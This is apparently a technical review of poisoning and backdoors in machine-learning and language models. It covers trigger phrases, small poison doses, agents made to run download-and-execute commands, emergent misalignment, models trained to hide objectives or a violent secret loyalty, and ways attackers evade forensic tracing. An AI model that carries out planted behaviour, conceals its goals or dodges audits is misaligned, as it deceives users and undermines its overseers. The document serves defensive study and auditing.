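# Tracing and repairing machine learning models trained on poisoned data

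## How training data is manipulated and what a repair can change

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a machine learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, dates the first known attack, on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Attacks on spam filters, malware scanners, image classifiers and chatbots followed. Developers tend to start with a deployed model that does something it should not, and must work out whether the training data caused it, which part of the data was responsible, and what to change. Researchers first developed methods for this on image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn from far more data, much of it written by people the developers do not know.

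### How one example moves the weights

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. An image classifier outputs a label. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and produces text one token at a time. Between input and output, the model's layers compute intermediate numbers, called activations, which change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

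Training changes the weights. Each training example $z$ has a loss $\ell(z,\theta)$, which is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the wanted output little probability. The gradient of the loss contains one number per weight: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta),$$

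where $\eta$ is a small step size. An example's gradient is therefore a description of how training on it would change the model, which is why Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, prefer it to the example's wording as a guide to what the example does.

The same step also changes the loss on another example $z'$, to a first approximation by $-\eta\,\nabla \ell(z',\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$. Learning $z$ therefore lowers the loss on $z'$ when the two gradients point in similar directions, and has almost no effect on it when they are at right angles. Real training averages the gradients of many examples in each step, and each step starts from the weights the earlier steps produced. By the end, no identifiable part of the weights holds only the effect of $z$, so nobody can remove that effect just by deleting particular weights.

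Language models go through several rounds of this, each on different data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. In the first round, pre-training, the 32-billion-weight model learned only to predict the next token, on about 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly web text. A shorter round on selected mathematics, code and question-answering data followed. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on prompts paired with good replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common forms of preference training. Developers can train a separate reward model on the pairs and then train the language model to earn high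 scores from it, or they can use direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without a reward model. Many recipes, including Olmo 3's, end with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Everything after pre-training is called post-training.

### A planted phrase

Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 support conversations to answer customers and approve refunds. A contractor who supplies the transcripts secretly adds 200 invented ones. In each, the customer writes "per our usual arrangement" and the agent grants a refund without looking up the order. The trained model handles ordinary requests properly but refunds anyone who uses the phrase.

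This planted behaviour is a backdoor because it appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the phrase, but in images it can be a small patch. BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST credits as the first backdoor attack, put such a patch on some training pictures and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the model still handles inputs without the phrase normally. All 200 planted transcripts contain the phrase, so their gradients reinforce one another on inputs that contain it, while thousands of honest transcripts train the model to behave normally on other inputs.

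If the 200 transcripts had come from an old export, written under a laxer refund policy and included by mistake, they would be contamination, which is harmful or mislabelled training data that nobody planted on purpose. The training step is identical in both cases. The difference matters to the investigator because a contractor who planted one phrase may well have planted another, while an export included by mistake gives no reason to suspect other planted phrases.

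The invented transcripts make this a dirty-label attack, because a reviewer who read one would see that the agent's reply is wrong. A clean-label attack uses examples that would pass such a review. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same test. The contractor could instead take real cases in which a refund was due and add the phrase to the customer's message. Every reply would then be correct, but the phrase would still predict a refund. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, but they suit the common situation in which an attacker supplies the examples and someone else labels them.

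The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Sanderson and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,M(T(x)) \in B\,\right],$$

where $D$ is a set of test prompts, $T$ adds the trigger, $M$ is the model and $B$ is the set of unwanted behaviours. If the retailer takes 500 requests that deserve a refusal, adds the phrase and gets 450 refunds, the rate is 90%. The figure means little without the rate on the same requests minus the phrase, because a model that refunds everybody would score well too. It also presupposes $T$. A developer who does not know the phrase cannot compute the number at all, and a low rate for one phrase is no evidence about the next.

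### How little data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training set. Researchers had long expressed an attacker's budget as such a percentage, which made large models look safe because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is more text than most attackers could plant. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran every configuration with three random seeds.

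Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that has learned the association writes gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, on 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a visible success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

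The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250. In the successful attacks, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

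The researchers chose gibberish, a harmless behaviour, partly because it was convenient to measure. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that this behaviour can be measured directly after pre-training, whereas a backdoor that writes vulnerable code shows up reliably only after further fine-tuning. The company left open whether the count would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The researchers also did not test whether the pre-training backdoor would persist through realistic post-training.

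In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps. They pre-trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer, using only clean data after pre-training. The poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as notes on a software change, stating that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs a script. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, roughly 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. General benchmark scores after pre-training did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models scored 58.5% and the clean one scored 58.3%.

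Much smaller doses had much less effect. With 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish, the command appeared on 1.4% of triggered prompts. That result comes from a single run with a rare string as the trigger, and even at the full dose the rare string had worked far less well than the file paths. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour, measured before post-training. More generally, a tiny fraction of the data can be enough, which makes the poisoned documents hard to find by reading samples.

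An attacker must also get the documents into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in website comments. They replaced the comments on archived pages and ran the pages through the public filters used for Olmo 3. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, so the overall chance was about 0.13% per page. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final corpus would have to try around 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories on which DeepSeek R1 later trained, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

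### Effects far from the subject of the data

In the refund example, the harm resembles the data that caused it, but training on narrow bad examples can also cause broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and found that the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not arise from secure code or from insecure code framed as teaching material. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the insecure code, not on the code alone.

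In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment in four model families. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o grade the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
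| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Nearly the whole drop in the two GPT models comes from the code being insecure. Qwen3 lost 11 points even when it was fine-tuned on secure code, so the fine-tuning itself accounts for about a third of its drop. Comparing Qwen3 only with the original model would have overstated the effect of the bad data.

Training data other than code can also cause broad misbehaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. However, most of this data was synthetic. With human-written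 data, the researchers saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was already slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned.

Emergent misalignment needs no trigger, and the data behind it may be poison or contamination. It is harder to investigate because that data can be about a different subject from the model's bad behavior. A developer who searched the training set for bank robberies would find nothing, because the cause was advice about cars.

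### Where a repair can act

The retailer can intervene in four places. It can act on the model's outputs, for instance by blocking any refund for which the model has not looked up the order. It can change the weights, by further training or by pruning (removing parts of the network). It can delete the 200 transcripts from the training data and train again. Or it can act on the source of the data, the contractor, whose other deliveries may have gone into other models.

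A filter leaves the model unchanged. Further training changes the weights, but its effect depends on what the developer knew when choosing the examples. If the retailer collects bad refunds from its logs and trains the model to refuse them, it is still working from observed outputs, so this counts as output-level remediation, as does the filter. This approach needs no knowledge of the cause and can start the same day, but it may miss behaviour that has not yet appeared in the logs. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can persist through standard safety training.

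Root cause analysis traces a failure back to the data that caused it and, where possible, to the source of that data. NIST uses the term for poison forensics, the first system to trace a reported failure to planted training examples. If the tracing succeeds, the retailer learns about the contractor and can look for a second phrase. If it finds only some of the planted transcripts, the rest will go into the next model too.

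### Residual corruption

How good a repair is depends on what it leaves behind, and that requires a standard of comparison. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, supply one. Let $S$ be the full training set, $S_m$ the manipulated part and $A$ the training procedure. The ideal is the model that the clean data alone would have produced, $M^* = A(S \setminus S_m)$. Residual corruption is the difference between the repaired model $M_r$ and this ideal over all possible inputs,

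$$M_r(x) \ \text{ against } \ M^*(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

including every $x$ that nobody has tested. An attack success rate of zero covers only the inputs in the test. It is compatible with a second trigger, with a changed tone towards some group of customers, or with a tendency that shows only after more training.

The definition needs two refinements. Training involves chance, so $M^*$ is a range of models. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, one 4-billion-weight agent had a success rate of 20.0% with the rare-string trigger, while the average over three seeds was 10.5%. A difference of that size between two clean runs would not count as corruption. A repair can also do damage, for example by lowering accuracy on everything. Applying the same repair to $M^*$ and comparing the two models again would separate this damage from the effects of the manipulated data.

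In a laboratory, $M^*$ is available because the experimenter planted the poison and can train without it. Hu and colleagues did so, and their clean models never issued the malicious command on any prompt they tried. Outside the laboratory, developers rarely have $M^*$, partly because training it is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took 56 days to train on 1,024 graphics processors, or about $2.75 million at market prices, and frontier models are far larger. About 47 of those days went into the stages before post-training, so undoing a poisoned fine-tuning set costs much less than undoing a poisoned web crawl. Graf and colleagues warn that mitigating a poisoned crawl may require retraining from scratch. Developers who build on another company's model usually lack the pre-training data as well.

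Nobody knows all of $S_m$, and spending more money on retraining does not solve this deeper problem. Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of a classifier's training images, then retrained from scratch without the manipulated images they treated as identified. Even with 80% of them identified, retraining did not remove the harm. In a set of 50,000 images, that would leave about 100 manipulated images in place. A retrained model therefore approximates $M^*$, and how closely it does so depends on the tracing.

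Developers therefore have to infer what poisoning has left behind from tests, activations and experiments on smaller models, and a reassuring test can mislead them. Sanderson and colleagues planted a trigger phrase during supervised fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. About 90 poisoned examples gave the trigger a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training afterwards brought that rate close to zero in every model they tried, so by the usual measure the backdoor was gone. But poisoning a reward model's preference data, which failed on its own even at a rate of 5%, worked when the fine-tuning data had also been poisoned. The researchers conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. The evidence is indirect, because the poisoned preference training in these runs replaced clean training rather than following it. It does show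 that the fine-tuning poison left something in the weights that later training could build on.

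## Establishing from a failure that training data may be the cause

Suppose a supervisor at the retailer notices that the model refunded a customer without looking up the order. One bad refund does not show that anyone poisoned the training data. The investigator should first save the exchange exactly as the model received it, including the operator's hidden instructions and any documents the system retrieved, and then rerun it on the same weights with the same settings. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the investigator should measure the failure rate over perhaps 50 runs instead of relying on one. If the failure recurs, the investigator can change one thing at a time by removing the retrieved documents, rewording the message, moving a suspicious phrase into another customer's request, or trying the same prompt on a model that was not trained on the retailer's transcripts.

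### Rival explanations

At least five explanations could fit the same bad output.

| Explanation | Observation that favours it |
|---|---|
| Crafted input, such as a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards) | The failure depends on the exact input, and models with different training data often fail on it too |
| Ordinary error | Similar inputs fail at a similar rate and share no unusual feature |
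| Contamination | Ordinary requests of one kind fail, and matching training examples have an innocent history, such as an outdated export |
| Tampering with the weights | The deployed file differs from the final saved version, or repeating the recorded training does not reproduce the failure |
| Planted data | One feature carries the failure from input to input, and training examples with that feature show the same bad behaviour |

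None of these observations is conclusive alone. A jailbreak phrase can also cause the same failure in different prompts, but it tends to work on related models too. "Per our usual arrangement" should have no special effect on a model without the retailer's fine-tuning.

Some explanations are quick to check. If a bad output comes from a poisoned document that the system retrieved, removing the document should stop the output. Comparing cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes) shows whether someone altered the weights after the developer saved them. Banerjee and Aarne consider tampering with the weights a lower priority than poisoning of the pre-training or post-training data, but the hash comparison takes only minutes.

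*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for whether a classifier's failure came from poisoned data rather than a crafted input or an ordinary error. The system groups the training data by its effect on the model's weights, then approximately removes the influence of each group in turn. If poison caused the failure, removing a group of clean data should leave the failure in place. Failures from crafted inputs and ordinary errors depend on fine details of the whole model, so removing any large part of the data should change the result. The researchers tested 100 crafted inputs from each of four attacks, and 100 ordinary errors, on each of five datasets. The system attributed none of them to poisoning.

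That result covers models that output a single label. The test also cannot distinguish deliberately planted data from accidental contamination, because a batch of examples mislabelled by accident would also produce a failure that survives the removal of other data. The investigator has to know where the examples came from to tell the two apart.

Training can also cause a failure that no single dataset accounts for. After Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in a cybersecurity test in 2026, Anthropic searched the model's training for the root cause of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. This kind of reasoning had become rarer across the company's successive models, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to newer training environments.

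### Evidence to preserve

An investigator cannot recreate most of the necessary evidence after a failure. Shan and colleagues assume access to the exact input and output, the model, the training pipeline and the full training data. CodeTracer, the system Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) present in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, needs only the fine-tuning data and one reported prompt with its bad completion. It does not need stored gradients, which large providers typically discard because they take up too much space.

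Saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate points in training, make tracing more accurate. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured this in federated learning, where many clients train on private data and send only weight changes to a central server. The experiment had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. With 10 checkpoints, the method found every malicious client but also wrongly flagged three honest ones. With 50, it classified every client correctly. Storing 150 checkpoints, along with every client's changes, took about 15 gigabytes for a small image classifier. Large language models need far more space per checkpoint.

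The developer also needs a record of the order in which the model saw the data, because without it a change between two checkpoints can't be traced to the examples used between them. Each part of the data needs a provenance record showing who supplied it, when it arrived and how it was processed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of this kind, along with tamper-proof logs. The developer should also hash the data as training reads it because, as Shan and colleagues point out, an attacker can break into a server after the data has been screened but before training begins. A record made at delivery would not show whether the data was altered afterwards.

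Provenance has limits even when the logs are sound. For text from the web, the record may lead only to a page address and an anonymous comment. *UTrace* (2024), which covers training on private data held by several owners, warns that owners may be unavailable by the time a failure appears, and that attackers may spread poison across several contributors' datasets. Shan and colleagues consider reliable, tamper-resistant provenance an open problem.

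### Dating the change

With checkpoints, the investigator can find when the behaviour began. Suppose the retailer saved 64 at equal intervals during fine-tuning, and the last one grants the bad refund. If the behaviour persists once learned, every checkpoint after the first one with it will also have it. The investigator can then repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range, eliminating half of the candidates each time. Since $\log_2 64 = 6$, six tests find the first checkpoint with the behaviour.

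| Checkpoint tested | Bad refund? | Possible first checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | 33–64 |
| 48 | Yes | 33–48 |
| 40 | No | 41–48 |
| 44 | Yes | 41–44 |
| 42 | No | 43–44 |
| 43 | Yes | 43 |

The behaviour appeared between checkpoints 42 and 43, an interval of about 316 transcripts. If the contractor's transcripts entered training as one block, that interval is in or near the block. If the retailer shuffled the data, the interval contains only about three of the 200 planted transcripts, and roughly 130 came earlier. In that case, the behaviour appeared once the model had seen enough of them. Dating the onset of a behaviour is more useful for distinguishing between training stages, as when researchers compared OLMo 2 checkpoints before and after preference training.

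A binary search through training checkpoints fails if the behaviour comes and goes. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for a politician whenever a prompt contained a fixed sentence. The backdoor appeared between 640 and 832 training examples and reached a 100% success rate by 896. But the model also began to make the declaration without the trigger. These misfires peaked at 21% of prompts after about 1,024 examples and fell to 1% by 16,000. An investigator looking for the start of the misfires could test a checkpoint from the middle of training, find almost none, and discard the earlier half, where they had peaked. The backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted during fine-tuning would cause the same mistake, because preference training later suppressed it.

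The search can also go wrong by chance. If a checkpoint misbehaves on a share $p$ of attempts, $n$ attempts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.2$, ten attempts miss the behaviour 11% of the time and thirty miss it 0.1% of the time. After one wrong result, every later test is in the wrong half of the checkpoints. A behaviour that grows gradually has no natural onset, so the investigator must choose a threshold in advance. Testing all 64 checkpoints avoids assuming that the behaviour persists once it appears. This takes about ten times as much compute as six tests, but requires no retraining.

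### How much outputs reveal

These steps start from a reported failure. Without one, an auditor must first find out whether the model has a hidden behaviour. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes between methods that rely on interacting with the model (black-box), methods that use its weights or activations (white-box), and analysis of the training data.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues compared such methods in an auditing game. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, with differing levels of access, to find that objective. The model was trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, and it did so by, for example, putting chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team trained it. The model first learned from synthetic documents describing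 52 such flaws. Further training taught it to exploit them and to conceal that it did so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never exposed the objective under realistic conditions, but that it could be recovered with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features a person can interpret. Less direct prompting revealed some information. The model mentioned the supposed flaws in 1.2% of samples when the researchers had it write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person text about the assistant.

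Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its activations. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to stick to an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to finding the objective. The researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on an unfamiliar model.

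The replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues gives another reason to keep old checkpoints, since an auditor with only the final model would have missed what an earlier checkpoint revealed. Automated questioning readily drew the hidden objective out of their 70-billion-parameter Llama model until the last round of training, which taught concealment. The rate at which the model revealed the objective then fell almost to zero, even when the questioner had already been given it.

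Good prompting can work better than access to a model's activations. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI investigator with an ordinary chat interface identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised that to 58.0%, more than any tool that used the model's internals. The gain came mostly from models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour. Models that had learned from example conversations, as the retailer's model did, were harder to audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also found only marginal gains from deeper access to a model. Neither comparison included searching the training data, so neither is evidence against giving auditors access to that data.

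### Auditing a narrow secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's main experiment, published in May 2026, shows that black-box audits can perform badly when a behaviour is narrow. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them for that politician's benefit, the model encouraged harmful acts such as violence. The 60,237 training conversations also included near misses, in which the model refused because the user was not extreme or the politician was different. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, but at most once in 100 conversations about a different politician.

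The researchers gave auditors five levels of knowledge. At the first level, auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, they also knew that these objectives can include secret loyalties. The third level added the conditions that activate the loyalty, the fourth replaced those conditions with the politician's name, and the fifth gave both. At each level, the researchers applied five prompting techniques, with 30 completions for each technique on each model, and ran 20 automated audits of each model with the tool Petri.

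At the first three levels, the five techniques detected nothing in 1,800 completions from four models (the three sizes and a variant trained without the refusals). Knowing the activating conditions did not help, and knowing the politician's name helped only a little. With the name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% of completions from the smallest and largest models and 17% from the middle one. When poisoned conversations made up only 3% to 12.5% of the data, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than 3.3% of completions, even with the name.

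With full information, Petri elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models. But it also elicited loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits of the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model, so such answers alone could not establish that anyone had planted a loyalty. Substituting other politicians' names was more informative. Across the five prompting techniques, the 7-billion-weight model showed loyalty to the real target in 18% of completions, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. An auditor who did not already suspect the right person would have to repeat this comparison for every plausible name and condition.

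Detection rates were low partly because the loyalty activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set, not only because it was concealed. It therefore had little chance to appear in some audits. A more capable attacker might produce a loyalty that activates more widely, which could be easier or harder to find.

Looking at the training data worked much better. The researchers had another language model rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were. At a poison rate of 12.5%, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three top-rated conversations was, which is still enough to start an investigation. These counts are small, and the poison was easy to recognise because it openly encouraged violence. A sample of 100 would also almost certainly miss poison as sparse as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.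 A concrete failure lets the investigator search for related examples instead of sampling at random, and finding the trigger in the reported prompt narrows the search further.

### False reports

A report can itself be an attack. One of the contractor's competitors could invent a bad refund that resembles the contractor's honest transcripts and report it to the retailer. A tool that searches for training examples similar to the reported output might wrongly trace the failure to the contractor. Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly, and acknowledge that fabricated reports could mislead CodeTracer. Rerunning the saved prompt should expose a report of something the model never did. Shan and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the attacker crafts an input that actually makes the model fail and leads the tracing system to an innocent supplier. They expect this attack to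 require access to the training data.

Honest data suppliers can be accused even when the reported error is genuine. In one of Jia and colleagues' image experiments, scoring clients only by their influence on the reported error led to 10 of the 80 honest ones being accused. Clients with many legitimate examples of the wrongly assigned label also scored highly. All ten false accusations disappeared when the method also compared each client's influence on a second, unrelated input with the same label. *UTrace* notes that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners, and therefore aims for a high detection rate with few false accusations.

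Suppliers can also manipulate attribution scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang and Deng (2024) studied schemes that pay suppliers according to how much their data contributes to a model's outputs. By altering their data, attackers increased their payments by 185% to 643% with one method and by at least 200% with another. Although the experiments concerned payment rather than blame for failures, they show that a high score can reflect manipulation by the supplier as well as the data's ordinary contribution.

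Shan and colleagues propose human review as a safeguard, as do Gao and colleagues. A test Anthropic reported in January 2026 provides some evidence that people notice what automated audits miss. Working alone, Anthropic's auditing agent identified one of three models built to carry out sabotage, and a person who read the most suspicious transcripts caught the other two. Clearing an innocent supplier is a different task, though. A reviewer who sees only the tool's report and the matching examples may repeat the tool's mistake, so the reviewer also needs the original logs, the provenance record and the dated checkpoints. If the accused supplier's data entered training only after the behaviour began, that data cannot have started the behaviour.

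## Finding the planted examples behind one reported failure

The retailer now has a bad refund it can reproduce, a rough date for when the model learned it, and 20,200 transcripts, 200 of which caused it. Poison forensics starts from that single failure and searches the training data for the examples planted to cause it. Recall is the share of planted examples that the search finds, so low recall leaves poison in the data. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were planted, and when it is low, the search casts suspicion on innocent people.

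### Why single examples are the wrong target

Removing one transcript at a time and retraining would not reveal the planted ones, because the model would still learn the phrase from the other 199 and the bad refund would remain. Testing every combination is infeasible, since 20,200 transcripts have $2^{20{,}200}$ subsets.

Influence functions also score training examples one at a time, using gradients to estimate the effect of giving an example more or less weight. Shan and colleagues tried them on the BadNets patch attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, precision and recall stayed below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million pictures, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

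Their own system looks for groups of training examples. It splits the training set in two, discards a part that it can show did not cause the failure, and repeats this on the remainder until it can discard nothing more. The researchers assume that the attacker planted at most half of the data and could not alter the rest of the training pipeline.

### Splitting, forgetting and comparing

The system begins by describing each training example $x$ with a gradient,

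$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F(x),\text{NULL}),$$

where $F$ is the trained model and NULL is an artificial "no knowledge" label that gives every class the same probability. A model that knew nothing about $x$ would answer this way, so the gradient describes how the weights would have to change for the model to forget $x$. Forgetting honest pictures moves the model back towards its random starting point, whereas forgetting planted ones moves it towards a model on which the attack fails. Planted examples therefore tend to have similar gradients even when the pictures have little in common. To save time, the system uses only the weights of the final layer, and on large models only a random 1% of those.

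K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the examples into two clusters by their gradients. To test a cluster $D_1$, the system makes a copy of the model forget it. This "functional unlearning" fine-tunes the copy to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1}\ell(F(x),\text{NULL})\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1}\ell(F(x),y),$$

where $D$ is the full training set. The copy becomes ignorant about $D_1$ and keeps what it knows about everything else. Retraining without $D_1$ would be the more faithful test, but it would take too long to repeat for every cluster.

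Finally, the system compares the original model $F$ with the copy $F^-$ on the reported failure, an input $x_a$ to which the model gives the wrong label $y_a$. It declares the cluster innocent if

$$\ell(F(x_a),y_a)\;\ge\;\ell(F^-(x_a),y_a).$$

Both losses are measured against the wrong label, so a low loss means the model is confident in its mistake. If the model is just as confident after forgetting $D_1$, the mistake did not depend on $D_1$. In the BadNets experiment on CIFAR-10, the original loss averaged 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong label. It fell to 0.02 (98%) after the model forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 (0.1%) after it forgot a poisoned one.

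Forgetting clean data makes the model more confident in its mistake because poison makes up a larger share of the remaining data. Shan and colleagues prove that if a cluster passes the test, removing it does not lower the share of poison in the remaining data, provided the model minimises its loss exactly. Their proof for realistic training assumes a convex loss (one with a single valley), which neural networks do not have, so the evidence for the test is mainly experimental.

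### Results on classifiers

Shan and colleagues ran nine combinations of attack and dataset and traced 1,000 failures in each. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% throughout. These five combinations cover the range of attacks:

| Attack | Training data | Share planted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Physical backdoor (eyeglasses) | Photographs of faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
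| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Malware backdoor | Features of Windows programs | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

Witches' Brew and Bullseye Polytope are clean-label attacks without a trigger. They alter training pictures imperceptibly so that the model mislabels one picture the attacker chose. Even the gradients of these planted pictures are close to those of clean ones, so the system needs more rounds to isolate them. On CIFAR-10, it took an average of 10.7 rounds for Bullseye Polytope and 3.2 for BadNets, which uses a trigger.

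Older defences did much worse when adapted for tracing. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, reached 98.7% precision on BadNets but found no trigger for the eyeglasses or the malware, so there was nothing to search for.

The system missed about 3% of the eyeglasses photographs. To check whether these mattered, the researchers deleted only them from the poisoned training set and ran the attack again, which lowered its success rate by 0.08%. Deleting the same number of planted photographs at random lowered it by 1.02%, so the missed photographs had apparently contributed little. The Bullseye Polytope attack showed a similar pattern. When the researchers let the attacker alter the pictures more strongly, the attack's success rate rose from 29.2% to 97.6%, and the system's recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4%.

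The eyeglasses result is reassuring, but the experiment measured only what the missed photographs add to an attack that already works, with the other planted photographs still in place. It did not test whether the missed photographs could sustain a weaker backdoor by themselves, and they are the only planted photographs left after an investigator removes the traced ones and retrains.

### Attempts to evade the search

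Shan and colleagues simulated attackers who tried to evade the tracing system. These attackers knew the whole training pipeline and every detail of the tracing system, and could change each input value by up to 10%. One attacker moved the gradients of planted examples towards those of clean ones. On a face recognition model, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while tracing precision was still 95.9%. Moving the gradients even closer made the attack fail completely. Another attacker added 10,000 clean pictures, altered to fill the gap between the planted and clean examples. Precision fell to 94.1%, but the attack worked only 21% of the time. Attackers who tried to split the poison into two distant clusters could not get them far apart, probably because examples with the same trigger and the same purpose have similar effects on the weights.

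In all of these tests, hiding the poison weakened it. *UTrace* describes an easier trick that exploits the comparison of losses. The attacker gives many of the planted pictures random labels, so that the model leans only slightly towards the wrong answer. Making the model forget the poison then changes the loss very little, so the poison looks harmless. The paper tested this on a method related to Shan and colleagues' system but simpler, which unlearns one data owner's entire contribution at a time. With one malicious owner among ten, the method caught the owner in every case of ordinary BadNets but in only 22% of cases with the noisy labels. Jia and colleagues found that the original system also does less well when some classes have far more training examples than others, which can happen without an attacker.

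### Tracing code completions without gradients

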